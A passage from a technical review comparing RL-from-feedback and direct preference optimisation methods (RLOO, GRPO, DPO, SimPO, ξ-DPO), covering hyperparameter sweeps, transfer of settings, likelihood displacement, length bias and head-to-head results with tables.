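REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, simplifies training further by treating the whole response as one action. It multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by its reward minus a baseline, which can be the average reward so far in training. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k responses to each prompt and sets each response's baseline to the average reward of the other k − 1. If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the highest-scoring one has a baseline of 0.33 and an advantage of 0.27. Neither algorithm needs a critic, so the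 program holds three models in memory instead of four.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's output to the dataset's response. For each task and base model, all policies were trained against the same learned reward model.

| Algorithm | Critic | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping | Baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
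| REINFORCE | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Replacing the critic with a running average did not reduce performance, as the second and third rows show. RLOO's further gain is partly due to extra computation, because it generates two or four responses to each prompt.

The size of PPO's deficit is less certain. In the Llama dialogue experiment, where the deficit was largest, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39 for the unclipped version and about 60 for RLOO. Such short responses suggest that the PPO run went wrong. A failed run would support the claim that PPO is hard to tune, but it would be weak evidence of how well a properly tuned PPO performs. The deficit was smaller on summaries, where the unclipped version led by less than three points.

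Ahmadian and colleagues also describe RLOO as robust to β and to noise in the rewards, based on a comparison with RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the best of several sampled responses. With β at 0.25 or above, RAFT gained less reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference model. Adding random noise to the reward model's scores also hurt RAFT more than RLOO. RAFT discards all but the top-scoring response, so one misleading score can decide what it learns. The tests did not include PPO, so they don't establish that RLOO tolerates a wider range of β than PPO.

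### What GRPO removes and adds

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also uses several responses to one prompt as the baseline. For response i, with reward r_i in a group whose rewards have mean r̄ and standard deviation s, the two methods' advantages are

$$\text{RLOO: }\ \frac{k}{k-1}\,(r_i-\bar r),\qquad\qquad \text{GRPO: }\ \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

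The RLOO formula is equivalent to the leave-one-out rule, so the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor and GRPO's division by s. GRPO then applies its advantage to every token and keeps PPO's clip. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, not part of the reward, and that the critic GRPO discards is typically as large as the policy.

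| Setting | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's initialisation, learning rate and any pretraining | Yes | No | No |
| λ for advantage estimation | Yes | No | No |
| Clip range | Yes | No | Yes |
| Responses per prompt | Can be 1 | At least 2 | At least 2, usually more |
| Reward normalisation | Optional | Optional | Built in, by group |
| β, policy learning rate, batch size, temperature, response length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
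| All settings of the reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dividing by s removes the scale problem described at the start of this section. If every reward doubles, so does s, and the advantages stay the same. The division also strengthens the training signal from accurate reward models whose scores differ too little, such as Narrow in the earlier comparison with Wide. In a large group, GRPO's division would reduce Wide's push on the best response from 28 times Narrow's to about 1.2 times.

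The drawback is that the effective β now varies by prompt. While s stays fixed, dividing the rewards by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s. If the scores for one prompt spread a tenth as widely as those for another, the first prompt's effective β is a tenth of the second's. When small differences in a reward model's scores for good responses are mostly noise, GRPO enlarges that noise to the size of a real difference.

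*OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of these advantages depends on group size, how varied the rewards are and the convention for computing the standard deviation. The usual conventions divide the sum of squared deviations by either the number of responses or one less, and the choice changes the advantages by 13% for a group of four but by less than 1% for a group of 64. Larger groups either take more computation or leave fewer prompts in each batch. With 512 responses per batch, groups of four cover 128 prompts and groups of 64 cover eight. The paper also discusses Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias towards longer responses in the original GRPO loss.

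Group size also matters outside language models. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) replaced the critic with a group average and matched or exceeded PPO on standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks. It identifies group size as one of the main design choices.

### Learned rewards and verifiable rewards

Much of the later work on critic-free training is on reasoning, code and other tasks where a program can often check the answer. *Every Step Counts* (2026), for example, trains models to write database queries, and its reinforcement-learning baselines are all critic-free or group-based. Results on such tasks only partly apply to RLHF, because program-checked rewards and learned reward models cause different problems for GRPO.

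A verifiable reward is often just 1 or 0. If the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, a group of 8 responses has a 66% chance of containing no correct answer, compared with 4% for a group of 64. Group size therefore affects which problems the policy can learn from.

A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so almost every GRPO group produces nonzero advantages, even when the model cannot reliably rank the responses. A larger group gives a better estimate of the average score but cannot correct an error that the reward model makes throughout the group. GRPO can therefore remain stable while training the policy towards the wrong responses.

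Removing the critic also leaves the problem of over-optimisation unsolved. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study this problem, and they reported each policy at the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts. If true quality peaks before that reward does, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with gold reward models, a more efficient optimiser may pass the quality peak in fewer steps.

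## Hyperparameter sweeps and failures of single-stage methods

Critic-free algorithms such as GRPO still need a reward model and its settings, whereas DPO keeps only five of the two-stage pipeline's fourteen main settings. Recent sweeps suggest that even these five can be hard to tune, because many reasonable values can fail and values that work for one model do not always work for the next.

### A grid of learning rates and β

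Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran DPO on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT and then one DPO pass over 258,622 preference pairs from Dolci, a public dataset that accompanies the OLMo 3 models. The researchers tried the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁶) and β (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04) on every model and added further combinations at each size, for a total of 70 settings. They scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat tests judged by another language model, and the other seven are static tests, such as school mathematics and common-sense questions, which a program can score.

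A DPO sweep at 4 billion parameters covered 16 settings, with learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and β from 0.01 to 0.08. The best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points in chat quality, so the best model's response would win 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst model's. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3%, but the worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. If the 176 points describe the best of the 16 settings, the worst is about 119 points below SFT and would lose to it two times in three.

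None of these values is extreme. The lowest learning rate is Rafailov and colleagues' default, and the highest β is just below their default of 0.1. However, each setting was run only once, so an unknown part of the spread is due to chance. The difference between the best and worst of 16 runs also tends to overstate the effect of the settings, because the best run is likely to have been lucky and the worst unlucky.

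### Why the loss is a poor guide

Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO loss on 1,300 held-out pairs was a poor guide for choosing settings, although comparing it takes little compute. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best setting in the grid and 1 is the worst. The setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.62 for chat quality and 0.50 for the static tests. At 0.6 billion parameters, it was the worst setting for chat. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between low loss and good benchmark results was only 0.10 to 0.18.

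Part of the problem is that the loss contains β. A policy with a log-ratio gap of 50 on some pair has a loss on that pair of 0.47 if β is 0.01 and 0.13 if β is 0.04. Comparing learning rates only within one value of β removes this problem, but the loss's correlation with overall benchmark results still ranged from −0.67 at the smallest size to 0.67 at the largest. The share of training pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly does not depend on β in this way. Its correlation with benchmark results was at least 0.95 for the two smallest models, but −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 for the others.

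More searching did not make the loss a better guide to chat quality. In preliminary runs, the researchers used an optimiser to search for the lowest loss, trying 20 settings at each model size. At 1.7 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss ranked 16th of 18 on chat. As with reward models, performance on held-out pairs poorly predicted the quality of the policy's own responses.

A team therefore has to generate and judge responses for every candidate setting and decide which benchmarks matter. The table gives the best setting at each size, with the learning rate first and β second.

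| Qwen3 size | Best for chat | Best for static tests | Best for all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 |

For the two largest models, the best learning rate for static tests is ten times the best one for chat. The chat benchmarks mostly agreed on which settings were better, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84. The static tests hardly agreed (−0.10 to 0.27), partly because they measure very different skills.

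The lowest β in the grid was 0.01, so the true optimum could be lower and could differ between models. The last column therefore doesn't show that β should always be 0.01.

### Settings that do not transfer

Teams often reuse settings from a related model. To test whether this works across model sizes, Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine shared settings by chat quality at each size and compared the rankings. The rankings for the 0.6B and 1.7B models were similar (a correlation of 0.70), as were those for the 4B, 8B and 14B models (0.48 to 0.82). But settings that were good for models of 1.7B or less tended to be bad for models of 4B or more, and every correlation between the two groups was negative, down to −0.72.

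Random seeds alone are unlikely to explain the negative correlations, because noise should pull correlations towards zero, not below it. The results at 0.6B are the least reliable, though. When a second judge, Gemma 4, scored the same responses, its ranking of the settings correlated at −0.27 with the first judge's, compared with at least 0.90 at every larger size.

The difference in size between two models does not predict whether settings will transfer between them. On all eleven benchmarks, the best shared setting for the 1.7B model was almost the worst for the 4B model, with a regret of 0.997. The best shared setting for the 0.6B model had a regret of only 0.29 on the 8B model, which is 13 times as large. Settings could also fail to transfer between models of similar size from different families. The correlation between Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B was −0.40.

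The researchers then replaced Dolci with UltraFeedback, keeping the same SFT models. For each dataset, the table shows the best of the nine shared settings, judged on all eleven benchmarks, and the regret from using the other dataset's best setting instead.

| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci setting on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback setting on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
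| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst of the nine on the other. This gives a regret of 1.00, but regret is scaled to the gap between the best and worst settings, so it doesn't measure how much quality the model lost. The best settings on UltraFeedback all had the highest learning rate in the grid, and most had the highest β, so the real optimum may lie outside the grid.

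Dataset size could explain part of this reversal. One pass over Dolci takes about 2,031 steps, compared with 469 for UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs, and a shorter run may need a higher learning rate to move the model as far. Nika and colleagues' theory also predicts that the best β falls as the number of pairs grows, and that it should be about twice as high on UltraFeedback as on Dolci. The shift from 0.01 to 0.04 is in the predicted direction. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so this one comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

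Whatever the cause, a published DPO recipe is only a place to start searching when the model or the dataset changes.

### The price of a search

Mahadik and colleagues used 11,849 H100 GPU-hours, 8,454 for training and 3,395 for evaluation, not counting SFT or failed jobs. A run with the 14B model on Dolci took about 165 GPU-hours on average, so training with just the nine shared settings takes nearly 1,500. Runs with the 8B model took about 105 GPU-hours on Dolci and 19 on UltraFeedback. The PPO runs in *ODIN* took about 88 A100 GPU-hours each for a 7B model. The hardware and data differ, but a DPO run on a large dataset doesn't necessarily use much less compute than a PPO run. DPO saves compute because the search doesn't have to be repeated for every reward model.

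Stopping runs early can reduce the compute a sweep needs. After about 30% of training on Dolci, the ranking of the settings resembled the final one, with correlations of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the setting that led at this point finished best, whereas the one copied from the 1.7B model finished nearly last. On UltraFeedback, the correlations for chat quality at 30% ranged from 0.65 to 0.85.

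Training nine settings on the 14B model to 30% and then finishing only the best three takes about 790 GPU-hours, compared with 1,490 for finishing all nine. This carries some risk because early rankings are least reliable at this size. Rankings can also change suddenly. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7B model was only 0.08 after 20% of training but recovered to 0.72 by 30%. The early checkpoints came from runs whose learning rate was scheduled to decay over the full pass, so results may differ for runs planned to end at 30%.

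Automatic search helps only with enough computing time. The researchers simulated several search methods on surfaces fitted to their completed runs. With computing time for about two full runs, no method beat random choice. With eight times that budget, conformalised quantile regression beat it under all four ways of fitting the surface. Because the simulations used no new training runs, they are better evidence about search methods than about the best DPO settings.

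### DPO against its variants, away from the best setting

A method's best result matters less to a team that can do only a few runs. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore compared three losses across ranges of hyperparameter settings: DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a dataset about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from a different dataset about the same subjects. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

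The three methods scored similarly at their best settings. The scores came from a separate reward model, which also determined the results of the comparisons with the SFT model.

| | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| Win rate against SFT | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Average length in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from SFT | 55 | 41 | 44 |

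The methods differed more away from their best settings. Ahrabian and colleagues compared the models at the 75th percentile, those that outperformed three quarters of the runs with the same method. They describe DPO's drop from its best result to this point as sharp, unlike the drops of the other two methods. DPO won 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO when both were at their best and 44.3% at the 75th percentile. The other two methods also had higher average scores than DPO across all settings.

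Most of the failed DPO runs had learned too little. Many hardly improved on the SFT model, and their KL divergence stayed low as a result. In the Qwen3 sweep, by contrast, the worst settings made the model worse than before DPO.

The comparison depends on which settings the researchers tested for each method. They varied β fiftyfold for DPO, from 0.01 to 0.5. The range was 3.5-fold for length-normalised DPO, and for SimPO it was 2.5-fold for β and 3.2-fold for γ. A wider range is likely to include more bad values. The researchers widened each range until results levelled off or varied extremely, but a team that only tried values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 might see a smaller drop. They also tested 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, against five values of β for DPO, so SimPO had more chances to produce a good result.

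### Weak baselines

Researchers usually tune a new method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Meng and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had reported weak results for existing methods because they underestimated how much tuning matters. For every method they tested, they searched four learning rates as well as the method's own settings. The best learning rate differed between methods, and the choice greatly affected the scores. After this tuning, many variants of DPO had no advantage over DPO.

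Their own method also needed tuning. The table shows the settings they chose for SimPO in four experiments.

| Starting model | β | γ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, own SFT | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3 8B, own SFT | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each SimPO experiment uses a different γ and a different learning rate. Two of the four γ values fall outside the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend. Setting γ to zero lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 4.7 points for the first Mistral model but only 1.2 points for the second. The researchers list the need to tune γ by hand among SimPO's limitations. For their main table, they still tried more combinations of these settings for SimPO than for DPO, with two values of β and six of γ against three values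 of β.

### Taking the setting from the data

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, try to remove the need for this search. They argue that β and γ are hard to set because their effects depend on how far apart the two responses in each pair are, which varies across datasets.

Their analysis of β starts from each pair's weight in the gradient. Ignoring γ, this weight is proportional to βσ(−βΔ), where Δ is the average log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The table shows how the weight changes when β doubles.

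| Pair | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Already well separated (Δ = 0.5) | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| In the wrong order (Δ = −0.5) | 4.6 | 9.9 |

Doubling β roughly doubles the gradient from a wrongly ordered pair and cuts the gradient from a well-separated pair to less than a fifth. β therefore also determines which pairs the model learns from, and the best value depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains.

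Fan and colleagues tested γ by training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO. On pairs whose responses were close together, reducing γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs whose responses were further apart, the same change lowered it slightly, from 31.5% to 30.2%. However, β was 2 for the close pairs and 10 for the others. SimPO multiplies the gap in average log-probability between the two responses by β, so a γ of 6 requires a gap of 3 when β is 2, but only 0.6 when β is 10. The higher β could explain why γ mattered so little for the pairs that were further apart.

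ξ-DPO divides the gap by the size of the two average log-probabilities added together. If the averages are −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.5 for the rejected one, the result is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. Multiplying both averages by β would change nothing, so β drops out. Training then pushes this ratio towards a target, ξ, and almost ignores pairs that have already passed it. To choose ξ, a team computes the ratio for every pair before training and takes a high percentile. Fan and colleagues recommend the 95th percentile for data labelled by a strong reward model, which they expect to contain closer pairs, and the 99.9th for data labelled by a weaker one.

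ξ-DPO scored 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in four experiments. Its score hardly changed when the percentile moved between 90 and 95 for one dataset, or between 97 and 99.9 for another. These are narrow ranges that the researchers chose around their own recommended values, and the highest percentile was the best in both. They judged the type of data by the reward model that had labelled it, so this judgement is itself a setting. The learning rate also remains to be tuned.

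Comparing their scores with those of Meng and colleagues shows how uncertain such gains are. Both groups used the same public preference data for Mistral 7B Instruct and reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Meng and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 20.3 |
| KTO | 24.5 | 19.4 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 22.3 |
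| SimPO | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| ξ-DPO | – | 33.2 |

DPO improved the model by 9.7 points in one paper and by 1.3 in the other. The untrained model's scores also differ by 1.9 points between the papers, so the evaluations were not identical. But the DPO results differ by more than twice ξ-DPO's reported 3.0-point lead over SimPO. When only a new method's inventors have tested it, a lead of this size could easily come from how the baseline was tuned.

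### Over-optimisation with no reward model

Bad settings can damage a DPO model in several ways. One is over-optimisation, which can happen without a separate reward model because DPO has its own proxy to exploit, the implicit reward. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, credit several 2024 papers with identifying the problem, including one by Rafailov and others that followed the original DPO paper.

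As Meng and colleagues raised γ in SimPO, the implicit reward ranked a growing share of held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. High values of γ also lowered the probability of the chosen responses, and Meng and colleagues observed that this could eventually make the model's output degenerate.

With a separate reward model, a team can at least compare the proxy score of the policy's new responses with human judgements. Standard DPO generates no responses during training, so its training curves don't directly measure the quality of the policy's responses. To assess that, the team has to save checkpoints, generate responses from them and compare the results. It can then stop training early, but it has to choose when, as well as choosing β and the learning rate.

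β does not give a simple way to prevent the problem. Raising it reduced the KL divergence from the reference model for both DPO and SimPO. With the Mistral model that Meng and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves, however, lower values gave better AlpacaEval 2 scores despite the larger divergence. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be useful. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, a β as high as 10 gave better results. The distance at which quality starts to fall therefore seems to depend on the starting model.

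### When the chosen response also becomes less likely

DPO training can lower the chosen response's probability along with the rejected one's. Im and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, a term they take from a 2024 paper by Razin and others. They illustrate it with three responses, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under the reference model. The only training pair marks B as better than A, and C never appears. The table shows two possible results of training.

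| | A (rejected) | B (chosen) | C (not in the data) | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | Change in A and B's total, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Displaced policy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.645 | 0.72 |
| Policy that keeps the total | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.645 | 0 |

Both trained policies make B twice as likely as A, so their DPO loss is the same. In the displaced policy, the chosen response has lost a third of its probability, and the model now produces C 70% of the time. No one has judged C, so it could be a good response or a harmful one.

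Nearly identical pairs can make displacement easier. Meng and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Pal and others on mathematics data, where changing one token can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". The tokens before the answer are the same in both responses, so their probabilities cancel in the DPO loss. For example, a model might give the shared opening a probability of 0.8 and, after it, give "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.3. After training, these three probabilities might be 0.4, 0.9 and 0.05. The gap in log-ratios would have grown by 2.2, so the loss would be lower. But the probability of the whole correct response would have fallen from 0.48 to 0.36, because the model would be less likely to write the opening.

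DPO can improve a model's responses even as displacement lowers the probability of the chosen ones. Im and colleagues measured how the log-probabilities of individual tokens changed after training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely. A few such tokens can account for much of the drop in a whole response's probability. The model may therefore avoid one particular wording while keeping the rest of what it has learned, which would explain the improvement.

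### Two remedies for displacement

Pal and others proposed adding a term to the loss that keeps the probability of the chosen response from falling, much as SFT does. ORPO's loss contains a similar term. Meng and colleagues' results provide mixed evidence for such terms. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | SFT term in the loss | Mistral 7B, own SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct |
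|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 28.1 | 40.5 |
| DPO | No | 21.8 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | No | 22.2 | 35.3 |
| KTO | No | 38.5 | 38.8 |
| ORPO | Yes | 42.2 | 36.9 |
| RRHF | Yes | 4.8 | 37.8 |

ORPO improved the first model's mathematics considerably, but so did KTO, which has no SFT term. RRHF, an older ranking method, has the term but removed almost all of the first model's mathematical ability. None of the methods improved the second model. The loss functions also differ in other ways, so these results can't isolate the effect of the SFT term. Meng and colleagues suggest displacement as one possible cause of the declines in mathematics, along with the training data, the hyperparameters and the format of the test prompts.

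Im and colleagues object that an SFT term pushes the chosen response up even when its probability has not fallen. They instead penalise any change in the total probability of the two responses. The last column of the three-response table shows this penalty before weighting, calculated from the logarithm of the change. It is 0.72 for the displaced policy and zero for the policy that keeps the total, so the combined loss is now lower for the second policy. For real responses, they use probabilities normalised by length, because the probability of a response with hundreds of tokens is extremely small. If the total has fallen, the penalty acts most strongly on the least likely tokens, which include the few that DPO has pushed down furthest.

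They report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. As with ξ-DPO, the inventors tested their own method. Their modified DPO also normalises the original loss by length. That change alone brought small gains in experiments by Ahrabian and colleagues, so a gain over ordinary DPO may not come from the penalty alone. The penalty does not reduce the hyperparameter search, because it adds a weight, λ, to DPO's β or to SimPO's β and γ.

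### Longer responses

DPO can also teach a model to write longer responses. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so small changes add up over a long response. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.02 raises the log-ratio by 1 for 50 tokens and by 4 for 200. If the chosen response in a pair is the longer one, the policy can widen the gap between the two log-ratios by making each token of the chosen response slightly more likely. Labellers and automatic judges often prefer longer answers, so the chosen response is the longer one in many pairs.

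Dividing by length removes this advantage. In experiments by Ahrabian and colleagues, the best length-normalised DPO model's responses were 16% shorter than the best DPO model's, and the best SimPO model's were 23% shorter. The reduction largely disappeared when they included worse settings. Among the top quarter of runs, length-normalised DPO produced more of the very longest responses than DPO.

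Responses can get shorter after DPO and longer after SimPO, even though SimPO normalises by length. In Meng and colleagues' comparison on AlpacaEval 2, responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct became about 3% shorter after DPO, while those from Gemma 2 9B became about 17% longer after SimPO. On held-out data, they found that the correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.59 for DPO, 0.34 for SimPO and 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation. Yet the DPO models' responses were no longer than the SimPO models' responses, so the correlation alone doesn't predict output length.

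Another remedy, R-DPO, keeps DPO's sum over tokens and adds a length-difference term weighted by α. It changed DPO's length-controlled win rate by −0.6 to +2.3 points in the four experiments Meng and colleagues ran. Removing length normalisation from SimPO had a much larger effect, cutting the first Mistral model's win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. The model also began to write long, repetitive text.

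### Settings that the remedies bring back

| Problem | Remedy | Effect on the list of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Stop early | Adds a stopping point |
| Displacement | SFT term on the chosen response | Adds a weight |
| Displacement | Penalty on changes in the pair's total probability | Adds a weight, λ |
| Length | Length-normalised DPO | Adds none, but β needs a new range (1 to 3.5 in the tests) |
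| Length | R-DPO | Adds a weight, α |
| Length, and the mismatch between training and generation | SimPO | Adds γ and removes the reference model |
| Tuning of β and γ | ξ-DPO | Replaces both with a percentile |

Length-normalised DPO is the easiest to adopt because it adds no hyperparameters. The others enlarge the search unless their values can be copied from earlier work, and the transfer results for β and the learning rate give little reason to expect that. A grid with three learning rates and three values of β needs nine runs. Adding three weights for an SFT term and three for a length penalty raises that to 81. At 165 GPU-hours each, 81 runs of the 14B model would take about 13,400 GPU-hours, more than Mahadik and colleagues used for their entire study.

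## Head-to-head comparisons of final quality

A long hyperparameter search may be worthwhile if the method then produces a better model. In six studies, researchers trained models with both reinforcement learning and DPO, and the results conflict. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO, while Xu and colleagues found the opposite. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found that PPO beat DPO, but by a small margin. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) placed DPO near the top of 17 algorithms and PPO in the middle. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found that the ranking of methods changed with model size. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that the training data often mattered more than the method.

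| Study | Models | Tasks | Tuning | Reward | DPO data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, GPT-J 6B, Pythia 2.8B | Film reviews, summaries, dialogue | Film reviews: four KL targets for PPO, four values of β for DPO. Elsewhere: almost none for DPO | Learned; also the true reward for film reviews | Offline | DPO ahead |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 7B, Code Llama 7B to 34B | Dialogue, safety, programming | PPO: several components and β. DPO: batch size and β | Learned for dialogue and safety; test results for programming | Offline, and in repeated rounds | PPO ahead in most tests |
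| Ivison and colleagues | Tulu 2 13B | 11 benchmarks | PPO: β, batch size, epochs. DPO: an earlier recipe, checked in pilot runs | Learned | Offline | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Summaries, dialogue | Three values for each of three settings, for every algorithm | Learned; also a fixed rule | Online | DPO ahead of PPO, level with simpler reinforcement learning |
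| Li | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 7B | Mainly school mathematics | One learning rate and one β for all methods | Probably answer checks | Offline | Order depends on model size |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B | Summaries, advice and safety in a new domain | Main variable was the training data | Learned | Offline | Data often matters more than method |

### Summaries and dialogue

Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO and PPO on a task with a known reward function. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier both to label the preference pairs and to score the results. They tried four KL targets for PPO (3, 6, 9 and 12) and four values of β for DPO (0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5), in a sweep of 22 runs that also covered other methods. Every 100 training steps, they measured each policy's reward and KL divergence from the reference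 model. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

That comparison with the true reward suggests a problem with the PPO runs. With the true reward, PPO directly optimises the trade-off between reward and KL divergence that the researchers were measuring, so a PPO run that reached its optimum could not do worse than DPO. A faulty reward model can't explain the shortfall, because these runs didn't use one. The researchers had normalised the rewards and tuned PPO beyond the library's defaults, but the reported sweep varied only the KL target.

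DPO and PPO both started from the same GPT-J model for the Reddit summarisation task. With each method at its best sampling temperature, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's lead was wider on news articles, a kind of text that neither policy had trained on, where it won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

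People who compared Reddit summaries from the two methods chose DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 52% to 64%. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness and 47% when it didn't, so the prompt's wording changed which method won.

Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model for the dialogue experiment. They tested one that another group had published, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia 2.8B model. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO performed about as well or better.

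Xu and colleagues did get PPO to work on the same dialogue dataset. Their PPO policy scored 0.718 on a separate reward model, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.532 for the SFT model. This lead did not depend on careful tuning, because PPO also beat DPO in its plain small-batch version and with the worst β they tried. DPO stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 as β went from 0.05 to 0.2, so a better β would probably not have let it catch up with PPO. They kept DPO's learning rate at 10⁻⁶, however, and a better one might have.

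PPO's lead is less certain when the judge is not a reward model. In 100 direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO 42 times and DPO 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO 45% of the time and DPO 29%. PPO's lead on the reward model's scale also shrank to 0.040 when DPO trained on fresh responses that a reward model had labelled.

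The two studies therefore differ mainly in how well PPO worked. One team's PPO dialogue model couldn't beat an untrained model, while the other team's beat its SFT model even before tuning.

### Which pairs the safety data includes

Xu and colleagues' safety experiments show that which method performs better can also depend on the preference pairs. They used a dataset that labels each response for safety as well as helpfulness. They then removed the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and later also those in which both were safe. Helpfulness in the table is relative to a model that the dataset's creators released, and the safety rate is the share of responses that a separate model judged safe.

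| Preference pairs | PPO, helpfulness | PPO, safety rate | DPO, helpfulness | DPO, safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | 99.5% | −1.62 | 71.8% |
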